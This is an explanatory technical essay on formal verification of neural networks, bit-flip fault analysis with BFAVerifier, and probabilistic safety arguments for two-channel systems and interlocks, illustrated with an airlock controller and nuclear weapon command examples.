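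Rounding can also break a property without sabotage. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as its input rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes does. A proof in exact arithmetic that a network's output always rises with some input could therefore be wrong about the program that runs.

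The competition had the same problem. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the organizers have run each counterexample through a fixed version of the software. If it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome of borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

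The trusted base, premise T, also includes the verifiers. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one of them, ACT, gave ten such answers. ACT also reported proofs for all 200 cases in a test of vision transformers, while the overall winner reported 123. The test could hardly have exposed a false proof, because its designers had removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples, though ACT's result may still be a real advance. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

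### A network small enough to check by hand

All these proofs assume that the weights keep their values. The fault-inclusive method that Sandia applied to logic also works for networks, and a very small one shows how. Suppose the airlock had a network that takes the pressure difference across the outer door, *x*, and gives a number *y*. A positive *y* keeps the door locked. The network has two hidden neurons and no biases:

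> *h*₁ = ReLU(6*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(1*x*), *y* = 1*h*₁ − 1*h*₂.

The property is that *y* is positive whenever *x* is between 1 and 2. Without faults, *y* = 6*x* − *x* = 5*x*, so the property holds.

Each of the four weights is now stored as a 4-bit integer in two's complement, and any one bit can flip. The second neuron's input weight is 1, or 0001, and a flip can turn it into 0, 3, 5 or −7. Instead of testing each value, one can replace the weight with a range. The nonnegative values all lie between 0 and 5, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 10. Since *h*₁ lies between 6 and 12, *y* is at least 6 − 10 = −4. This bound is inconclusive because the property requires *y* to be positive.

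The bound is too loose because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which occurs at *x* = 1, with the largest *h*₂, which occurs at *x* = 2. Keeping *x* in the formulas gives a tighter bound. Since *h*₂ is at most 5*x*, *y* is at least 6*x* − 5*x* = *x*, which is at least 1. This covers three of the four flips. The fourth turns the weight into −7, which makes *h*₂ zero and *y* = 6*x*, so no single flip in this weight can break the property.

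With so few weights, it is also possible to list every flip:

| Weight | Stored bits | Values after one flip | *y* after each flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to *h*₁: 6 | 0110 | 7, 4, 2, −2 | 6*x*, 3*x*, *x*, −*x* |
| Input to *h*₂: 1 | 0001 | 0, 3, 5, −7 | 6*x*, 3*x*, *x*, 6*x* |
| *h*₁ to output: 1 | 0001 | 0, 3, 5, −7 | −*x*, 17*x*, 29*x*, −43*x* |
| *h*₂ to output: −1 | 1111 | −2, −3, −5, 7 | 4*x*, 3*x*, *x*, 13*x* |

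Three of the 16 flips make *y* negative, which would unlock the door. All three are in the two weights on the path through *h*₁, so if engineers protected those weights from flips, the property would hold for every remaining flip.

### How BFAVerifier works

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, do this for real networks with a tool called BFAVerifier. Checking each flip separately takes too long. If up to four bits of an 8-bit parameter may flip, the parameter has 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 possible wrong values, so an ACAS Xu network has more than two million faulty versions. BFAVerifier handles one parameter at a time, in three steps:

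1. It finds two ranges that cover every value the flips can produce, one for negative values and one for the rest. A single range across zero would give looser bounds.
2. It carries upper and lower bounds through the layers as formulas in the inputs, as in the hand calculation. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the range in half and tries each half again.
3. It collects the parameters that are still unsettled and passes them to an exact check.

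Most of the looseness comes from neurons that may be either on or off, because ReLU bends at zero and the formulas have to be straight lines. If a neuron's input can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the upper line rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 1 at an input of 1. At an input of 0, it allows an output of 0.5, but the true output is 0. These errors add up from layer to layer.

The exact check uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, with some of the numbers restricted to 0 or 1. Each neuron has one of these 0-or-1 numbers, which records whether it is on or off. Others select the altered parameter and its wrong value, and exactly one of these must be 1. The solver looks for an input in the region and a flip that together break the property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the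 property holds for all the remaining flips. This check always gives an answer in principle, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### What BFAVerifier found

Zhang and colleagues tested both networks that recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and retrained versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The digit networks had between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons and 4-bit or 8-bit parameters. The tests allowed up to one, two or four bits to flip, all in the same parameter. Each ACAS Xu case used a property that held when no bits were flipped.

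The paper counts a case as solved whether BFAVerifier proves or refutes it. The two outcomes mean opposite things for safety, so the table separates them:

| Networks | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 hidden neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, 30 to 250 hidden neurons (8-bit, one flip, unaltered pictures) | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digits, 300 hidden neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
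| Digits, 500 hidden neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

BFAVerifier proved only 8% of the ACAS Xu cases, although step 2 alone had shown that, for every property, an average of at least 98% of the parameters were safe. A network with 13,000 parameters can be 99.9% safe and still have 13 parameters in which a bit flip could be dangerous. BFAVerifier may have done better on the digit networks partly because their input regions were so small, often a single picture. In the two larger networks with 4-bit parameters, it proved all 120 cases with unaltered pictures, but only 76 of 120 when the pixels could vary by the largest amount tested.

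Size alone doesn't explain the differences. With one flip and unaltered pictures, a network with three layers of 50 neurons passed for all 20 pictures, while one with five layers of 50 failed for all 20.

Zhang and colleagues only partially checked the largest networks. For the one with 5,120 hidden neurons, they sampled 1,110 of about six million parameters. The largest network they checked completely had 500 hidden neurons and 130,000 parameters. In the tests on sampled parameters, using ranges made step 2 about 30 times as fast for the 8-bit networks, taking 15 hours of graphics-processor time compared with 488 hours for checking each flip separately. For the 4-bit networks, it was about five times as fast.

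The proofs also depend on a narrow fault model, which allows only one altered parameter at a time. Allowing two would mean considering 88 million pairs in an ACAS Xu network. The model covers a particle that flips neighboring bits within one parameter, but not across two. It also excludes flips in scale factors and intermediate results. BFAVerifier assumes that biases have as few bits as weights, but many deployed networks keep biases at 32 bits, where flips do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues say the tool could handle mixed precision by using wider ranges, but they did not test this.

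### How large a network can be verified

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, with 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 VGG16 cases, with a limit of about 20 minutes each. Each case covered small changes to one picture, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to all of them. These tests date from 2022, and nothing larger has replaced them, even though the number of teams grew from eight in 2025 to eleven in 2026. The 2025 figure comes from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

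The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A large network can be easy if the allowed change to its input is small enough, because nearly every neuron is then certain to stay on or certain to stay off, and the network behaves almost like a single linear formula. Much smaller networks can be harder. In a test with three traffic-sign classifiers of up to 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any of the 45 cases, and the best one refuted 36.

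A language model with seven billion parameters is about 50 times the size of VGG16, but the more relevant comparison is with transformers, the type of network that language models use. The two picture-classifying transformers in the competition had at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers had cut the number of layers to make verification possible. The language model is over 90,000 times larger. Another test used image-generating networks, some built with transformers, that had 500,000 to 68 million parameters but took only five numbers as input, far fewer than a picture or a text contains. The developers of NeuralSAT, one of the competing tools, have begun work on a method for large GPT models. Even if it succeeds, the specification problem will remain, because someone will have to state a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs for ordinary language.

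### The case for narrow properties

For image classifiers, a proof about one picture contributes little to safety, and the same objection can be made to a proof about a type of encounter that lasts less than a second. The objection is weaker for networks with few inputs, where the region a proof covers can include everything the system will meet. One set of tests in the 2026 competition uses networks with two to six inputs that certify whether a control system will stay safe. The property must hold for every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six.

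Safety also often depends on a few requirements that people can write down, even when the full task has no specification. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Nobody can state the right estimate for every set of sensor readings, but engineers can require that it stay within a given range under certain conditions, or that it move in the right direction when a reading gets worse. Several tools settled all 62 cases, proving 45. Each of the 17 failures gives the engineers a specific input to investigate.

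Verification can also be applied to a small network that guards a large one. The safeNLP tests involve classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, but they proved only 418 and disproved the rest. The proofs cover only the classifier, whose input is 30 numbers that a language model computes from the user's sentence. If the language model maps an unusual wording to a point outside the region a proof covers, the proof does not apply to that wording.

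BFAVerifier is useful even when the proof fails, because it lists every parameter it could not prove safe. Engineers can store those few parameters in triplicate or with stronger error correction, which requires far less overhead than protecting the whole network. As long as that protection works, the property holds for every flip in the fault model.

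## Comparing where the remaining risk sits

Engineers can use BFAVerifier's list of unproved parameters to decide where to add protection, but not to estimate how much risk remains in the whole system. For a verified controller, that estimate starts with the earlier bound on the chance of harm, which adds up the chances that each premise of the proof is false. With a fault model, the hardware premise can be split in two, because a harmful hardware fault is either missing from the model or included in it but not handled by the design.

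### Adding up the failed premises

If the airlock controller causes harm, at least one of these things must have happened:

- The specification left out or misstated something people need (*q*_R).
- An assumption about the environment was false (*q*_E).
- Part of the trusted base was faulty (*q*_T).
- A hardware fault occurred that the fault model leaves out (*q*_out).
- A hardware fault occurred that the fault model includes but the design does not handle (*q*_in).

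If none of them had happened, the system would have met a correct specification, and there would have been no harm. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

> P(harm) ≤ *q*_R + *q*_E + *q*_T + *q*_out + *q*_in.

This holds even if the events share a cause. Engineers need independence only when they multiply probabilities, not when they add them.

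| Term | What a proof can do | What engineers can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*_in | Remove it, if the trusted base is correct | How often the design survives injected faults | Very little |
| *q*_out | Nothing | Rates and patterns of bit flips | Whether the experiments missed a kind of fault |
| *q*_T | Reduce it, for example with a proved compiler | Past faults in the tools | Whether unknown faults remain |
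| *q*_E | Show which assumptions matter | Sensor errors in known conditions | Whether real conditions will be different |
| *q*_R | Expose contradictions | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |

Proofs help most with *q*_in. Johnson and Butler (1991), in *Design for Validation*, consider a computer with five parallel processors, each failing about once in 100,000 hours, and a target failure probability of one in a billion. To meet the target, the computer must survive at least 99.99982% of single faults. Showing this by experiment would require injecting over a million faults, which would take almost two years of non-stop testing at one fault a minute. A proof that no single fault can make the computer fail removes the need for the experiment. A wider fault model moves faults from *q*_out to *q*_in, where a proof can deal with them.

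Johnson and Butler accept that a proved design may still be wrong, because the axioms, the requirements or the prover may contain errors. But their method doesn't estimate how likely this is. Once engineers have proved a design correct, they treat it as correct in all later calculations, which amounts to setting *q*_R and *q*_T to zero.

Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) suggests that, with enough care, an assessor might put the chance of an error in the formal statements at about one in 10,000, the chance of a harmful gap in what the proof covers at about the same, and the chance that the prover accepted a false proof at one in 100,000. These add up to 2.1 in 10,000, about 210,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit for a weapon in normal environments. A flaw may never cause harm, so this comparison overstates the risk. But to meet the limit, the chance that an existing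 flaw causes harm during a weapon's lifetime would have to be below about five in a million.

Rushby also leaves mistakes in the requirements out of the total, because they would undermine the safety case for the whole system and not just the software. But Rushby says these mistakes appear to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, so the total may omit the largest part of *q*_R.

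Nobody has the data to check these figures. To support a figure of one in 10,000 from experience, engineers would need about 30,000 comparable specifications without an error. The developers of HACL* found two specification errors in nine years on that project alone. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects statistics on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect that safety arguments will always depend partly on expert judgment.

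### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplying two modest failure probabilities gives the chance that both systems fail only if the failures are independent. Two programs usually don't fail independently, even if separate teams wrote them, because some situations are harder than others. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails in a tenth of the hard situations and never otherwise. Each then fails once in 10,000 times, so if the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million. But in a hard situation both fail with probability 1/10 × 1/10, so they actually fail together once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed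 together far more often than independence would predict.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case where multiplying probabilities is valid. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One relies on about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that it has no errors. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no faults that could ever cause a critical failure.

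An airlock could use the same arrangement, with the outer door opening only if two controllers both agree. Controller A is complex, and engineers have tested it thoroughly. Controller B is small, and they have proved it correct. Consider an occasion when the door must stay shut. Let *p*_A be the chance that A wrongly agrees to open it, and *p*_B the chance that B's design is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

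1. The door opens wrongly only if both controllers fail. A perfect B never fails, so the chance of a wrong opening is at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still refuse to open the door on this occasion. The calculation assumes the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one occasion to the next. If *p*_A is already known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail this time.

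The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

> P(wrong opening) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If A fails one time in 10,000 and B has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the requirement for Sizewell B's protection system is the same figure.

A proof of B is evidence for a small *p*_B, but it shows only that B meets its specification, and perfection means never failing in a way that matters. The bound also covers only design faults, because Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures for simplicity. If a particle flips a bit in B, a perfect design can still give the wrong answer.

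The second controller also makes it more likely that the door stays shut when it should open, the equivalent of a dud in a weapon. If each controller wrongly refuses one valid request in 1,000, about two in 1,000 will fail.

### When both channels share a mistake

Suppose the teams behind A and B both took the clause about "the two pressures" to mean those in the cabin and the lock. When the lock is full of air and the crew has authorized an exit, both controllers will command the door to open onto a vacuum. The inequality still holds, because *p*_A and *p*_B are both 1 on such occasions, but the engineers' estimate of 10⁻⁷ was wrong. Tests of A would not have exposed the mistake if the testers had read the clause the same way.

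Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term *C*, the chance of a fault common to both channels:

> P(wrong opening) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. The bound then rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about 100 times the original figure. Improving the proof would barely lower the bound, which would still be just over 10⁻⁵ if *p*_B fell from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

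An Airbus A340 had a similar problem on February 8, 2005. Two computers managed its fuel, and the one that the system judged healthier was in control, but a fault prevented that computer's commands from reaching the fuel pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Two engines stopped over Europe, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning system.

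Even without a shared fault, nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail a test may wonder whether B's developers also misunderstood the requirements. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, therefore treat beliefs about the two channels as dependent. Another approach, described by Littlewood and Rushby, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident of the same for *p*_B, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. That still leaves up to a 15% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher.

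### Why tests cannot settle it

Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail in at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

An exception is a system that rarely receives an input but that engineers can test quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 16 days.

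A weapon controller may be closer to this exception than a flight computer because it is idle for most of its life. Suppose an emulator, a program that imitates the controller's processor, could run through a simplified weapon lifetime in a tenth of a second. The three billion lifetimes needed to support a claim of one in a billion would take about nine and a half years on one emulator, or three and a half days on a thousand, so the amount of testing would no longer be the obstacle.

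As Littlewood and Strigini point out, the main doubts are then about the test itself. Another program has to check whether each result is correct. If it contains the same misreading of "the two pressures" as the controller, all three billion tests will pass. If engineers put the chance of such a shared mistake at one in 1,000, no number of passed tests will reduce it. The simulated lifetimes also include only events that somebody thought of, and tests on an emulator don't show how the real hardware would behave in a fire.

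Tests on real hardware have a different weakness because the tested weapon is not identical to those in the stockpile. Epifanovskaya explains that some US flight tests use weapons with the nuclear explosive removed and sensors added, which changes the circuits. Others use a more faithful copy but collect no data on how the warhead performs. Malicious software could also detect the difference and stay inactive during a test, as the WannaCry ransomware did in 2017 when it detected it was running on a virtual machine. Epifanovskaya therefore recommends building the sensors permanently into every weapon.

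Testing can't establish that two channels fail independently either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers would have only about an 8% chance of seeing a joint failure in 100 years of testing, and they might well conclude that the programs were independent.

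The value of *p*_B is even harder to determine. A particular design is either perfect or not, so *p*_B expresses how confident assessors should be. No number of successes can prove that the design is perfect, though a single failure would refute the claim.

### Verified logic, networks and combinations of the two

In Littlewood and Rushby's argument, controller A doesn't have to be conventional software. It could be a neural network, with verified logic or a physical interlock as the second channel.

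| | Verified logic | Neural network | Network behind verified logic or a physical interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Short and explicit, but may have gaps | Mostly examples, with a few provable properties | Explicit for what the interlock forbids |
| Stored state | Few bits, which change during use | Up to billions of weights, which stay fixed | Both, but only the interlock's few bits need the strongest protection |
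| Effect of one flip | Often harmless, sometimes a forbidden action | Usually negligible, occasionally ruinous | The interlock still blocks forbidden actions if the flip is in the network |
| Detectability | Good if the codes have spare bits | Poor from the output, good with checksums | Visible when the network requests something forbidden |
| Value of redundancy | High for random faults, low for design errors | High for random faults if each copy stores its own weights, low for training errors | High if the interlock has its own inputs |
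| Accident behavior | Unpredictable once the circuit fails | Unpredictable, and possibly wrong before the circuit fails | Predictable only with a suitable physical interlock |

On specification, verified logic is better than a neural network because people can read its clauses, argue about them and test them by mutation. Mayo notes that developers have to describe undesired behavior in advance before a formal tool can rule it out. A network doesn't need such a description, which is occasionally an advantage. For example, the airlock's clauses don't require the inner door to stay shut while the outer door is moving. A network trained on recordings of careful crews might have learned to keep it shut, though nobody could rely on that without checking.

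**Stored state.** Larger networks store more bits that a fault could flip. A controller with 1,000 stored bits has at most 1,000 in which a flip could be harmful. VGG16, the large image classifier discussed earlier, would have about 1.1 billion bits with 8-bit weights, so it would stay within that limit only if fewer than about one in a million were harmful when flipped. In the 32-bit version, the sampled weights suggest that about 58 million bits are harmful when flipped.

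But a network's weights normally don't change after training, so engineers can check them against a checksum at any time and reload them from a protected copy. They can't do this with the controller's record of an authorization, because the correct value depends on what the crew has just done.

**Effect of one flip.** Neural networks tolerate bit flips better on average than verified logic does. In most of the quantized networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, even 64 random flips hardly changed the median accuracy. In the two-bit airlock controller, by contrast, one flip can create an authorization that nobody gave. Mayo describes typical digital designs as chaotic, meaning that a small change can spread through the whole system. Formal design can limit this, as the three-bit version of the controller shows, but only for faults its designers considered.

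A network's tolerance of most bit flips does not show that it would meet a weapon's safety limit. Such a limit concerns the worst outcomes, and a single flip in the wrong weight can make a network give the same answer to every input. An average is the right measure where one more mistake matters little, as when a network sorts holiday photos.

The three-bit controller detects an invalid code as soon as it reads one. A faulty network usually keeps producing output that looks normal, so detecting the fault requires a separate check on its weights. An interlock can also reveal a fault if the network repeatedly requests a forbidden action, but not if its wrong requests are allowed.

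Voting among three copies corrects a random bit flip in one copy's memory but not a mistake that all three contain, whether the copies are neural networks or controllers. Networks trained separately may make different mistakes, but a blurred picture is hard for all of them, so they probably fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. An interlock is a better second channel because it does a simpler job in a different way.

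Once a fire damages the processor, it makes little difference whether it was running a formally verified controller or a neural network. The network may fail sooner, because smoke in front of a camera can produce images unlike any in its training data. The fire may also destroy any verified logic that guards the network. Engineers can then rely only on a physical barrier whose behavior in such an accident they have already established.

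### Whether an interlock contains a network's errors

Suppose a network decides when to request that the outer door open, and the verified controller decides whether to allow it. The controller receives authorizations directly from the crew and has its own sensors for the inner door and the pressures. The proof of clauses 1 to 3 can treat the network's request as an arbitrary signal, so it holds without any proof about the network, even if the network is badly trained, has flipped weights or has been replaced by an attacker. This is a strong argument for interlocks, and it is correct for these three clauses as long as the premises of the controller's proof hold.

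The proof does not cover harms that the clauses leave out. For example, the network may wrongly classify an astronaut's suit as sealed. If the inner door is closed, the pressures are equal and the authorization is valid, the controller will still open the outer door, because no clause mentions the suit.

The multiplied bound also depends on the network staying as reliable as it was in testing. Suppose the network wrongly requests an opening in one of every 10,000 cases where the door should stay shut, and the controller has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. The bound is one in 10 million. If a flipped bit then makes the network always request an opening, *p*_A becomes 1, and the bound rises to one in 1,000. The interlock still protects the crew, but the network no longer adds any protection.

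**A network that supplies the interlock's inputs.** Suppose that, to save weight, designers replace the inner door's switch with the network, which classifies the door as open or closed from a camera image. The controller still checks that the inner door is closed before it opens the outer door, and its proof still succeeds. But the proof now shows only that the outer door stays shut unless the network reports that the inner door is closed.

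Suppose the network wrongly reports an open inner door as closed once in 1,000 times. With the switch in place, a wrong opening also required the switch to fail. If the switch failed once in 10,000 times, independently of the network, the combined chance was one in 10 million. Removing the switch makes a wrong opening 10,000 times more likely, at one in 1,000, even though the controller and its proof are unchanged. The network's error now violates premise E, the assumption that inputs are correct.

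Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* shows how a model checker can find this kind of weakness. In the example, two controllers receive the same sensor data, and a device raises an alarm if their outputs differ. Rushby first adds assumptions to exclude cases where errors in the controllers cancel out or match. The model checker then finds another failure, in which the part that distributes the data sends the same wrong value to both controllers, so they agree on a wrong output and there is no alarm. The proof succeeds only after Rushby assumes that this does not happen. If a network produced the data, this would amount to assuming that the network is never wrong.

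An interlock can act wrongly on a correct sensor reading if its designers chose a poor condition. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. They argue that engineers should measure how reliably such a condition indicates the real event rather than treat it as perfect. The same applies to a network's report that a door is closed.

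In another version, the controller has all its own sensors, but the crew decides whether to authorize an exit based on the network's on-screen report about the suit. If the screen wrongly shows "sealed", a crew member who trusts it gives a real authorization, which the controller can't distinguish from a well-informed one. All four clauses therefore hold even though the astronaut dies.

The person is a useful second channel only if they have evidence besides the network's report. If the network is wrong once in 1,000 reports and the crew believes nine out of ten of its wrong reports, about nine in 10,000 reports will be false and still lead to an authorization. If an astronaut also checks the suit's pressure gauge, the crew may catch most of these errors. In the false alarms of 1980 and 1983, officers had separate sources of data to compare with the warning. If one network had combined those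 sources into a single confident summary, the officers would have had less reason to doubt the warning.

The two numerical limits on nuclear weapons also do not cover this path to harm, because they apply only until a weapon receives its enabling inputs. If false information persuades a president to authorize an attack, the weapon can work exactly as specified and meet both limits. Better interlocks inside the weapon would not reduce that risk.

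The interlock argument therefore works only if the interlock's inputs do not depend on the network, and only for the harms its clauses cover. Some physical interlocks meet the first condition by design. An inward-opening door, for example, responds directly to air pressure rather than through a sensor or network. No similar mechanism can check whether a warning of an attack is true.

### Learned systems in nuclear weapons and command

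Published accounts of US weapon controllers, including those by Epifanovskaya and Mayo, describe programmed logic, not neural networks. For nuclear command systems, the main public evidence is policy statements. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Department of Defense committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement rules out a learned system that helps people interpret warnings.

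*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) reports that the Department of Defense is interested in AI for decision support and situational awareness. It warns that organizations used to validating conventional, deterministic software may be unprepared for how brittle and opaque many AI systems are.
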